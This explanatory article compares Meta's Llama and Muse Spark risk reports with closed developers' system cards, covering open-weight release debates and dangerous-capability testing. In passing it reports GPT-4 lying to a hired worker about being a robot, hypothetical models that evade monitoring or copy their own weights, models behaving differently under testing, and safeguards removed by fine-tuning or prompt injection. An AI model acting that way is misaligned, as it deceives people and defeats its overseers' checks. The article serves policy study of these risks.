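# Meta's Llama risk assessments compared with closed developers' system cards

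## The companies' reports and the releases they cover

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. From Llama 2 in July 2023 to Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta let the public download the models and run them on their own machines. Three rivals, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, kept their leading models on their own servers and offered access to them. All four companies published reports on the harm their models might do and how they tested for it. Meta's generally covered severe dangers, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, more briefly, even though no company can take back a model that people have already downloaded. People still disagree about how much testing an open release needs. In 2026 Meta turned to a closed model, Muse Spark, and published a far longer report on it.

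### What a release hands over and what a developer keeps

A language model converts text into numbers, runs a long calculation on them and converts the result back into text. The weights are the constants in that calculation. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains that they hold what a model has learned from its training examples. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights. Training Maverick and the smaller Llama 4 Scout took 7.38 million hours of processor time, according to Meta's model card, which Microsoft reproduces on its catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*.

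An open-weight release provides the trained model as a set of files. Anyone who has the files can run the model without sending data to its developer, which matters to a hospital or a bank with confidential records. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A university might do this to improve a model's performance in a minority language. The same technique can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and NTIA counted this among the main consequences of releasing weights.

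Llama is not fully open source. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta published the weights and the code for running them but not the training code. Meta's licences also set conditions. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of public material, summarises those for Llama 4. A company with more than 700 million monthly users needs separate permission from Meta, and people and firms based in the European Union get no rights to the models unless they are only using someone else's product. NTIA noted, however, that restrictions on use can be hard to enforce.

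With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of misuse over weeks, ask customers who they are, and close the accounts of people who break its rules. A developer of an open-weight model can publish filters too, as Meta did with Llama Guard, but it cannot make anyone use them.

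A closed developer can also withdraw a faulty model after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people were soon downloading it more than three million times a month. If the same fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but the faulty copies would have stayed in use.

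The contrast between open and closed models has limits. People use prompts to get closed models to answer requests they should refuse, and some closed developers sell fine-tuning. Download sites can remove a harmful open model, though Bengio and colleagues observe that this deters casual users more than determined ones. Access also varies by degree. Muse Spark started near the closed end, available in Meta's own products but with no API for outside developers.

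### What the reports are for

A model card is a document released with a model that describes its technical details, intended uses and test results. Researchers proposed the format in 2019, and it suits small translation models as well as large chatbots. A system card focuses on a model's dangers and the developer's safeguards. The one OpenAI appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the dangers OpenAI saw in the model's abilities and failings, what it had done about them before launch, and how well those measures had worked. OpenAI conceded that its safeguards "remain brittle in some cases". The labels overlap, and Anthropic called its document a model card for Claude 2 and a system card for Claude Opus 4. A closed developer's model card or technical report with the same focus is effectively a system card.

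Meta introduced the term "preparedness report" in 2026 for its published assessment of a model's catastrophic risks. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* presents the evidence behind the company's decision to launch the model. The standard for that decision is Meta's safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it does when they appear. Under this framework, a model that Meta rates "high risk" may be released only after safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Readers of such a report can therefore check the decision against a rule the company wrote beforehand, which an ordinary model card does not usually allow.

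Four terms recur in all these documents.

A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model could contribute to severe harm. In one common kind, borrowed from the training of security professionals, the tester sets up a computer system with a deliberate flaw and the model has to find text hidden in it. OpenAI gave its o3 model 100 such exercises, at high-school, college and professional level, according to a survey of company reports by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

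*Elicitation* is the effort a tester makes to bring out the most a model can do. A low score is reassuring only if the tester tried hard to raise it, because a model that fails the hidden-text exercise with one attempt and no tools might succeed with ten attempts and the ability to run its own code.

An *uplift study* tests people as well as the model. In a simple version, one group of volunteers troubleshoots a harmless laboratory procedure using the internet, a second group uses the internet and the model, and the difference in their results is the uplift. Such studies are slower and more expensive than a set of exam questions, but they come closer to measuring what a regulator wants to know, which is how much more a person could do with the model.

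*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. If a model recites a fact about a toxic chemical that any search engine returns, its release adds no risk on that point. NTIA set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal: it must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than from weights already in circulation. A model could pose much more risk than search engines do and still add almost none beyond an equally capable open model released a month earlier. A model's own score is therefore not enough to establish marginal risk; the developer also has to choose a comparison and publish it. NTIA also acknowledged that most research on what models can do uses models already released, so evidence for withholding a set of weights may arrive only after they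 are out.

### Four rounds of releases

Meta's major releases fall into four rounds, each with rival models from about the same time.

| Meta's release | Closed models of the same period |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | GPT-4 (March 2023), Claude 2 (July 2023), Gemini 1.0 (December 2023) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Gemini 1.5 (February 2024), Claude 3 (March 2024), GPT-4o (May 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) |
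| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (April 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), o3 (April 2025), Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
| Muse Spark (April 2026; closed) | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro (all early 2026) |

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is a single research paper that describes how Meta built the model, has a chapter on safety and includes the model card as an appendix. The closed developers' documents compared with it are OpenAI's GPT-4 report and system card, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, and Google's technical report on Gemini 1.0.

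Meta spread its assessment of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model of its generation, over a model card, a long technical paper called *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* with its own safety chapter, and a separate paper, *CyberSecEval 3*, in which Meta's researchers tested whether the Llama 3 models help with cyber attacks. The card only summarises work that the papers describe at length, so comparing the card alone with a rival's system card makes Meta look more careless than it was. The closed developers' papers for this round are scattered too. OpenAI released the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) in August, some three months after the model, and again as a paper in October. Anthropic wrote a model card for Claude 3 and added a supplement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google issued a technical report on Gemini 1.5.

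For Llama 4, the only source from Meta is the model card. *The Llama 4 Herd* has a title like that of the Llama 3 paper but is not a Meta publication. The Future of Life Institute counted the pages in this round of reports. Meta's card had about 14.5 pages in print, with roughly one on severe risks. The system card that o3 shares with a smaller model had 31.5 pages, 16 of them on severe risks, and Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17, with eight on those risks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 122 pages, 36 of them on severe risks, and was accompanied by a 25-page report on safeguards. Page counts are a crude measure, and three of these documents, including Meta's card, cover two models each. Still, layout is unlikely to explain even the smallest gap, between Meta's one page on severe risks and Google's eight.

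Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit on which the company had spent billions of dollars. The preparedness report is dated 28 April. Its counterparts are OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both of which Meta cites, and Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This round therefore compares a closed model with other closed models. An open-weight version followed on 15 October, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026).

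Models released around the same time can differ in capability, which affects how much testing one should expect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, Touvron and colleagues reported 68.9 per cent for the largest Llama 2 model and 86.4 for GPT-4; on a standard programming test the scores were 29.9 and 67.0. Llama 2 was closer to GPT-3.5, the older model behind the first ChatGPT. A developer has less to find in a weaker model, so a thinner section on catastrophic risk in 2023 is weak evidence of neglect. That reasoning soon applied less to Meta's models. Llama 3.1 405B scored 85.2 on the same exam, close to GPT-4's score sixteen months earlier, and by 2026 Meta judged Muse Spark competitive with all three of its closed rivals on most of the measures in its report.

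### Testing and disclosure

These documents contain only what each company chose to publish. A company may have tested more, and sometimes the documents show that it did. In the Llama 4 card, Meta states that it applied "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" for chemical and biological weapons, and that it built challenges to test the model's use in cyber attacks. It does not report the model's scores on any of these tests, so an outsider learns almost nothing beyond Meta's statement that it ran them.

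Meta withheld part of its description of Muse Spark's safeguards, saying that publishing it would weaken them. It also gave no figures for its tests of everyday content safety, but offered no such reason for leaving them out.

Scores published in different reports may not be comparable, so a gap of a few points could come from how the scores were calculated rather than from the models. When Meta compared Muse Spark with rival models, it took some of the rivals' scores from their system cards and added footnotes noting differences in the tests. Anthropic's score on one set of hacking exercises covered 37 of the 40, while Meta had run all 40. OpenAI's score on another set came from an earlier version with eleven scenarios instead of ten, and OpenAI had not disclosed how many attempts it made.

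A test that seems to be missing on release day may have been run but not yet reported. Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro card while the model was still a preview and promised a fuller technical report later. Meta published its Muse Spark report twenty days after the launch.

When a report gives no result for some danger, readers can safely conclude only that the company did not report one. To claim that the company never ran the test, they need an admission, and companies rarely make one. The *Llama 2* paper says that testing had been in English only, and that Meta was holding back a 34-billion-parameter model because there had not been time to red-team it sufficiently, meaning to have people attack it in search of failures.

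The same caution applies to closed developers, but leaving test results unpublished has different consequences for Llama. In the *Llama 2* paper and again in the Llama 4 card, Meta told developers to do their own safety testing before building products on the models. Those developers, rather than Meta, run the filters and answer to the users. Meta can use an unpublished test result when deciding whether to release a model, but the developers cannot use it.

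## Three positions on how strictly to assess an open release

Everyone accepts that a developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, but they disagree about what this means for testing. Some researchers hold that a developer should assess an open-weight model more strictly than a closed one. Others want assessors to measure only the danger that a release adds to what people can already do, and some opponents of regulation also want lighter duties for open developers. A position between these draws on documents from the US government and Meta. On this view, a model's capability should determine how strict the assessment is, and the form of release should determine which tests to run.

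### The case for stricter assessment

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made the fullest early case for this view, a few months after Meta released Llama 2. Several of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group. They did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to release, and they thought open-sourcing had so far done more good than harm. Their concern was with future models that could match people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, and that might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The argument runs:

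1. A developer cannot reverse an open release. As they put it, "there is no 'undo' function if significant harms materialize".
2. Users can disable the safeguards, and no known method reliably stops them.
3. Users with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune the model to give it new dangerous abilities, and nobody oversees them.
4. A model that behaved safely in a closed test may therefore behave differently after release.

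They concluded that anyone planning to open a highly capable model should conduct "more involved risk assessments than they would have otherwise", with extra red-teaming, more internal testing and release in stages. Assessors should find out how easily people could remove the safeguards and circulate an "uncensored" copy. Red-teamers should be able to fine-tune the model before release, because a developer cannot easily predict how others will modify it.

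Seger and colleagues thought that if safeguards are too easy to remove, it is better for the model never to have the harmful ability. Their example was the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its first version had a safety filter that users could easily switch off, so for later versions its developer, Stability AI, removed inappropriate material from the training data.

More recent evidence supports the premise about safeguards. Researchers who design tamper-resistant models often report that their safeguards survive fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked such models, even the best safeguards held for only several hundred training steps. An attack that needs thousands of steps might still take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues think that assessing the practical risks of releasing a model requires testing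 it after tampering.

The assessment is the developer's last chance to prevent harm by changing or withholding the model, but society still has other defences. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and NTIA expected that in many cases the most effective protections would not involve the weights. How much a pre-release assessment has to catch therefore depends on how good the other defences are, which varies from one danger to another.

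### The case for measuring only the added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds its approach around those other defences and calls for assessors to measure a release's marginal risk. The 25 researchers came mainly from universities and non-profits, and one, Joelle Pineau, worked at Meta.

They argue that fraud, hacking and forgery, and defences against them, existed long before open models, so an open release does damage only to the extent that it adds to the harm that gets past those defences. Closed models can add to that harm too, because people find ways round their safeguards. Openness also has benefits: it lets more people decide how a model should behave, lets them adapt models to their own needs, and supports research. They conclude that openness is not in itself a reason to treat a model as dangerous, and that critics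 who think a release is harmful should show what harm it adds.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for doing this. Suppose the danger is scam emails tailored to individual victims. The assessor first describes the threat and who would carry it out, then establishes how common such scams already are and what defences exist, such as spam filters. The assessor next looks for evidence that open models make the problem worse despite those defences, considers how easily new defences could handle the increase, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

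"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" compared seven published studies of misuse with its list of steps for assessing risk and found that only one had completed every step. It concluded that the other six could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk to society, though it did not say they were wrong.

Two worked examples gave opposite results. They judged the added risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new models too, and a closed developer would struggle to tell an attacker's request from a security professional's. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open models had let people with little expertise produce images of a particular person on a phone or a laptop, and nobody could withdraw the models already in circulation. A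 marginal-risk assessment can therefore count heavily against an open release.

The February 2024 result on security flaws depends on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. An assessor has to check both assumptions again for a more capable model.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged other limits. Their method does not include a way to weigh benefits against risks, so it cannot determine on its own whether a model should be released. It also does not cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. They left out AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative.

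A developer that uses a marginal-risk baseline must test the alternatives as well as its own model, so the baseline does not reduce the amount of testing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

### The case for lighter duties

The people who want lighter duties have mostly argued against regulation rather than against testing. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* described the fears of some open-source advocates, including Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and longtime member of Meta's board. They feared that the Biden administration was preparing restrictions that would in effect outlaw open source and leave "a tiny cartel of vastly powerful AI companies". On the day of the release, Mark Zuckerberg,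 Meta's chief executive, published an essay arguing that open-source development was best for the world as well as for Meta.

Zuckerberg returned to the theme in August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*. He described "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power could make it safe. Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under a permissive licence on the day the essay appeared.

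Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has not always treated openness as safe for every model. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he urged care because of the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

The strongest case that governments should ask no more of open developers than of closed ones, and perhaps less, combines four claims. Wide access stops a few companies or governments from controlling a powerful technology. Outsiders can inspect an open model and find flaws its developer missed. Both defenders and attackers can use the model. Finally, only a few large companies could meet heavy legal duties, so those duties would remove the other three benefits.

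The claim that open weights spread power concerns who should be able to use a model. It does not settle how thoroughly to test the model first, since a developer can test thoroughly and still release the weights. Seger and colleagues also doubted that open weights spread power as widely as their supporters suggest. Open weights let more people build on a model, but few of them have the computing power to develop a leading model themselves, and the original developer can absorb their improvements into its own products. The public gains little say over the larger decisions about AI, including whether to release the weights.

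Meta argued in its first Frontier AI Framework (2025) that releasing models allows "the broader community to independently assess the capabilities of our models". Kapoor and colleagues offered some support for this. They noted that closed developers regularly retire old models, so other researchers cannot repeat experiments on them, and that safety filters can make some research impossible. But they added that open weights make inspection possible without guaranteeing that anyone will do it. Answering some questions, such as where a model's biases come from, also requires the training data.

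Whether open release helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the type of danger. Publishing the code of ordinary software has tended to help defenders, because many people look for flaws and the fixes are often simple. Seger and colleagues expected the balance to shift towards attackers as models become more capable. Flaws in a model are expensive to study and hard to fix, and malicious users have good reason to keep the faulty version. This argument is strongest when the damage lies outside computing, because protecting a population from a new disease takes longer than the few days a software company may need to patch a program.

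The claim about cost is strongest for duties that apply after release. Kapoor and colleagues thought it "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers to take responsibility for what others do with their models, because developers cannot see or stop that use. The claim is weaker for testing before release, when the developer still has the only copy. Such testing can be expensive for a university or a small company, but Meta could afford to spend billions of dollars on the research unit behind Muse Spark.

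### The case for letting capability decide

One position is that a model's ability should determine how much testing it gets. If a model can barely help a novice make a weapon, releasing its weights adds little danger. If it could guide a novice through the whole process, even a closed release needs great care. The form of release still matters because it changes how harm could come about. A closed developer has to test whether its filters work, while an open developer has to test what people could do without any filters.

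NTIA's July 2024 report is the main government statement of the first half of this argument. It concluded that the evidence was not strong enough either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government watch specific risks, choose indicators and thresholds for each, and prepare responses for when a model crosses a threshold. If audits became compulsory, they would cover closed models too.

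A template in the report shows how this might work for weapons. Evaluators would ask how much expertise a person needs to make a particular weapon with the model's help, on a scale from a specialised doctorate to the knowledge of an average adult. They would also ask where the person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. The responsible agency would then choose its response based on both answers. NTIA wanted no restriction on the weights themselves without substantial evidence, and then only if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits.

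NTIA warned against using a model's size as a substitute for its capability. The government's definition of a potentially dangerous model covered models with tens of billions of weights. Llama 3 8B has too few weights to meet that definition, yet it outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests.

Closed models can show what open models will soon be able to do. NTIA called the delay before open models catch up the "policymaking runway", and Casper and colleagues cited estimates that it lasts six to twelve months. A closed developer's system card can therefore help an open developer decide what to test. If OpenAI or Anthropic reports that a new model gives meaningful help with a biological task, a developer about to release an open model of similar ability has good reason to run the same test.

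Meta's February 2025 framework applies to forthcoming models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". For each one, Meta chooses which evaluations to run based on comparable existing models and the planned form of release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly calls for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release when an open model exceeds the most capable closed models.

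Both rules compare a model's capability with that of other models rather than assess the harm it could do. A model slightly behind the leaders may fall outside Meta's scope clause even if it could give serious help with an attack, and the threshold rises whenever a rival releases a better model. Comparison with closed models can also mislead, because their developers can block dangerous requests. A somewhat weaker open-weight model may still be the most capable one that people can use without restrictions. For an open release, the more relevant comparison is with the best model already available for download.

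### When rivals' releases set the baseline

Comparing a model with existing ones is also difficult because the existing ones keep changing. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks of thirteen organisations as of October 2025 in a GovAI brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. At least six, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. In some cases this could let a company weaken its own safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model with less protection. Meta built the idea into its highest risk threshold, which a model reaches only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies that test in practice.

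They described two ways in which standards could slip. In a race to the bottom, one careless company releases a poorly protected model and the others relax their rules to keep up. In the slower version, risk rises too gradually for companies to notice. If every company accepted a release that raised the overall risk by 5 per cent over the level before it, fifteen releases would slightly more than double the total risk without any company breaking its own rule.

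The companies reasonably answer that strict safeguards on one model do little good if an attacker can use an equally capable model without them. Anthropic's framework describes the extra risk from relaxing its own safeguards in that situation as small, and commits the company to pressing the US government for regulation if it relaxes them. OpenAI set itself stricter conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the rival's position, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

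Williams and colleagues replied that the total risk from misuse stays level only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They thought the last condition unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more together. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of people using unsafe models. Loss of control is worse still. If one model carried a 1 per cent chance of it, a second could double the probability, and the two might also interact.

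Some of these difficulties are smaller for open-weight models. A company can download an open rival and test it directly instead of relying on what its developer has published. An attacker who can run one open model can often run another of similar size. But because Meta is well known, its release could bring the same ability to many more people than an obscure model would, so a matching score does not prove that the release adds no risk.

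Open releases also affect the rules for closed models. Microsoft's framework compares the company's models with other tools, including open-weight models. Open models always compete with closed ones, and users can remove the open models' safeguards. Williams and colleagues noted that Meta considers the benefits of a release as well as its risks, which could make it more willing to release models with fewer safeguards. They added that other companies might then relax their own safeguards.

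NTIA accepted comparisons with existing models but rejected the conclusion that an unsafe open release becomes wise because equally unsafe systems already exist. A developer could keep the comparison and guard against a gradual rise in risk by using two baselines. It could report how much risk its model adds to that of models people can download today, and how far its risk exceeds a fixed baseline. Williams and colleagues mention fixed baselines, such as the models available in 2023. The first figure would show what withholding the model would achieve, and the second would show any gradual rise that the first misses.

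### Where the positions part

The camps overlap more than their public arguments suggest. Elizabeth Seger led the paper calling for stricter assessment, and Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman helped write the paper on marginal risk. All three later joined Casper in calling for better ways to test open models that have been tampered with. The camps still differ mainly over which tests count and when outsiders should run them.

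The three positions differ on which dangers an assessment should cover. Meta's 2025 framework considers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In practice, this limited it to cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Seger and colleagues also included large-scale disinformation and surveillance. Kapoor and colleagues found the clearest added harm in fake sexual images, which would not be catastrophic in Meta's sense. That danger is less relevant to Llama models, which produce text rather than images, but it shows how much an assessment limited to extreme outcomes can leave out.

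The three positions divide less predictably on autonomy. Meta's 2025 framework does not list it as a separate danger, and Kapoor and colleagues set takeover scenarios aside. Even Seger and colleagues called it "more speculative" than misuse. Their examples were a model that evades monitoring, acquires money and computing power without permission, or copies its own weights out of the developer's control. Open release makes some of these tests pointless, since there is no central monitoring to evade and the weights are already public, but it makes others more important, because a developer cannot switch off an open-weight model that can earn money and keep itself running. Anyone who takes loss of control seriously therefore has reason to want open models in particular tested on long, independent tasks, while someone who considers it remote will see little value in such tests.

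There is more agreement that testing should match what downloaders can do than about how far to take it. Downloaders can remove a model's safeguards, and an assessor can learn little about the resulting risk from a score obtained with the safeguards on, whether the standard is total risk or added risk. Downloaders can also give a model documents and tools. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper. Nobody can test every modification, and researchers do not yet know which ones matter most. Kapoor and colleagues would want the assessor to justify each choice with a realistic account of who would attack and with what resources. Those who favour stricter assessment put more weight on the worst case, because a developer cannot correct an underestimate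 later.

The last disagreement is over whether public scrutiny after release can replace outside access before it. Open weights allow far more people to examine a model, and their findings can improve the next one. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that allowed independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. Such findings don't help with copies already in use, which is why Seger and colleagues wanted outside experts to have access before release. They recognised that companies might choose friendly assessors, and thought governments might need to require independent ones. Early access would not catch every problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave well for outside testers and differently for the people who download it.

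## Which dangers each company reported on

Meta wrote about chemical and biological weapons and about cyber attacks in all four rounds of releases, but the amount of detail varied. It gave no figures on these dangers for Llama 2, published detailed cyber results for Llama 3.1, went back to a few sentences for Llama 4, and published scores alongside its rivals' for Muse Spark. OpenAI shifted more steadily from describing these dangers to measuring them. Companies were least consistent in reporting on persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe.

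### Llama 2 and GPT-4

More than 350 employees, contractors and people from outside firms tried to get Llama 2 to give harmful answers on subjects such as crime, drugs and medical advice. Meta also tested whether the model could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, but Touvron and colleagues reported only that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated".

"Marginal" could mean that the model gave little help, or that it gave little more than a search engine would. Touvron and colleagues did not describe the weapons tests, so readers cannot tell which. The paper does give figures on everyday harms. With the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, the number of successful attacks per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining.

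OpenAI also gave few figures on severe dangers when it described GPT-4 four months earlier, but it said much more about its testers' findings. It recruited outside experts in fields including chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk. They tested GPT-4 and ordinary search engines on a set of weapons-related questions, and found that GPT-4 shortened research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. They also found that many of GPT-4's answers were vague, impractical or wrong. OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to let someone build a weapon, and that it would be most useful to people without scientific training.

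OpenAI did not publish the number of questions or the average time saved, so its account is hard to check. But it did compare the model with search engines, which is necessary to estimate marginal risk.

On cybersecurity, outside specialists reported that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at turning them into working attacks. If someone supplied background on the target, it could also write realistic phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money.

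On persuasion, OpenAI thought GPT-4 could "rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor. It based this on red-teaming and the model's results on related tasks, and reported no experiment on whether GPT-4 changed anyone's mind. OpenAI gave no rate for deception but described an example from an outside group's test, in which a worker hired online asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot and it said it had a vision impairment. Touvron and colleagues had experts on election fraud and misinformation among their testers but gave no separate finding on persuasion or deception.

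### Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o

A year later Meta went further than OpenAI on cyber attacks in one respect, by testing people as well as models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a study of 62 internal volunteers, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems and half novices. They first attempted a simulated attack using only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither the experienced volunteers nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

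Meta also ran the models through CyberSecEval, its published set of cyber security tests, and added new tests of phishing and automated attacks. Some of the results were:

- In a simulated ransomware attack, the models found services running on the target machine but never broke in. Meta made 20 attempts with the 70-billion-parameter model and 23 with the 405B.
- In simulated phishing conversations, the 405B model succeeded in 14 per cent of attempts and the 70B model in 24 per cent. Another AI model played the victim and a third role, the judge, also went to an AI model, so these figures may not carry over to people.
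- The 405B model complied with 10.4 per cent of prompts asking it to run malicious code, against 3.8 per cent for the 70B.
- Attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads worked against the 405B model 21.7 per cent of the time. Llama 3 models were on average easier to attack in this way than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro.

The last result reflects badly on Meta's models, and Meta published it with the rivals' names. Meta was less open about everyday content safety, where it used private tests and hid the competitors' names on the grounds that nobody outside the company could reproduce the numbers.

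OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 hacking exercises. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, the model, given ten attempts at each exercise, solved 19 per cent of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1 per cent at professional level. These figures show more clearly than Meta's how hard a problem the model could solve. Meta's tests covered more kinds of attack and included the human study. OpenAI reported no equivalent study of cyberattacks.

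The two companies' reporting was closer on biology. Meta had teams of two spend six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams used only the internet, while others also used Llama 3 models, and specialists then scored the plans. Meta found no significant improvement from the models and judged that releasing them carried a low risk of adding to such attacks.

Meta did not publish the number of participants or the teams' scores. A result of "no significant uplift" can mean that the model made no difference or that the study was too small to detect one. Meta stated that a preliminary study had confirmed that its sample was large enough, but without the number of participants, readers cannot work out how large an effect the study could have missed.

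OpenAI asked experts and novices questions about creating a biological threat and charted their pass rates. It randomly assigned them to answer with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. It reported that GPT-4o scored 69 per cent on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and it rated the overall biological risk as low.

Anthropic disclosed less about one of its results than either of the other two companies did. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, notes that Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without fully reporting its methods or whether the result was statistically significant. The review also found that no study comparing a model's help with ordinary internet access had shown a significant increase in risk. Meta's biological result was therefore in line with other research at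 the time, though outsiders could not check it in detail.

The clearest gap in Meta's coverage was persuasion. OpenAI tested whether articles and chatbot conversations produced by GPT-4o changed people's opinions on political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI also tested the model's voice on more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. AI audio clips shifted opinion 78 per cent as much as clips made by people, and conversations with the AI 65 per cent as much as conversations with a person. Little of the effect remained a week later.

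OpenAI rated GPT-4o low risk for persuasion by voice and just inside medium for persuasion by text. Text persuasion was the only danger rated above low, but the whole model was rated medium risk because OpenAI's overall rating follows the highest category. Meta's nearest equivalent was a phishing simulation, which involved no human subjects and no political content. It is unclear whether Llama 3.1 would have scored higher or lower than GPT-4o, and Meta's results cannot rule out a similar rating.

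### Spring 2025

By the third round, Meta's rivals had begun to report figures on most of the severe dangers, while Meta had stopped reporting them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what the companies had published about their newest models. The table below gives its ratings of how much detail each provided. In the table, "scheming" means working around human oversight in pursuit of a goal.

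| Danger | Llama 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 and o4-mini | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Minimal detail, no figures | Moderate detail, with figures | Moderate detail, with figures | High detail, with figures |
| Cyber attack | Minimal detail, no figures | High detail, with figures | Moderate detail, with figures | High detail, with figures |
| AI research ability | None reported | High detail, with figures | Moderate to high detail, with figures | High detail, with figures |
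| Scheming and deception | None reported | High detail | High detail, from an outside group | High detail |
| Pages on severe risks | 1 | 8 | 16 | 36 |

The Llama 4 card contains one conclusion about severe risk. The version on the download site Hugging Face, Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), states that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". The copy in Microsoft's catalogue lacks that sentence. Neither version gives a conclusion on chemical and biological weapons.

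The wording sets a high bar for concern, since a model could help with many ordinary attacks without making a catastrophe plausible. Meta also ran its cyber challenges on "peer models" but did not name those models or publish their scores. The card lists child safety as a third critical risk, a subject the Institute's comparison leaves out. The card has no section on persuasion.

The closed developers gave readers much more to examine than Meta did. Anthropic reported more than ten chemical and biological evaluations, including a trial measuring how much Claude helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. It concluded that Claude Opus 4 might help with such weapons and needed stronger safeguards. Google used three public question sets and assessments by specialists. It also published its cyber tests for others to use, so Meta was no longer unusual in doing that. OpenAI added two simulated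 attacks on a whole computer network to its hacking exercises.

The page counts make some of these differences look larger than they are and obscure others. Meta's two human studies of Llama 3 and its cyber test results take up fewer than three pages but are more informative than many longer descriptions would be. The Institute's count for Google excludes a linked 45-page paper on whether models can evade oversight, and its count for Anthropic excludes a 29-page assessment of Claude's behaviour.

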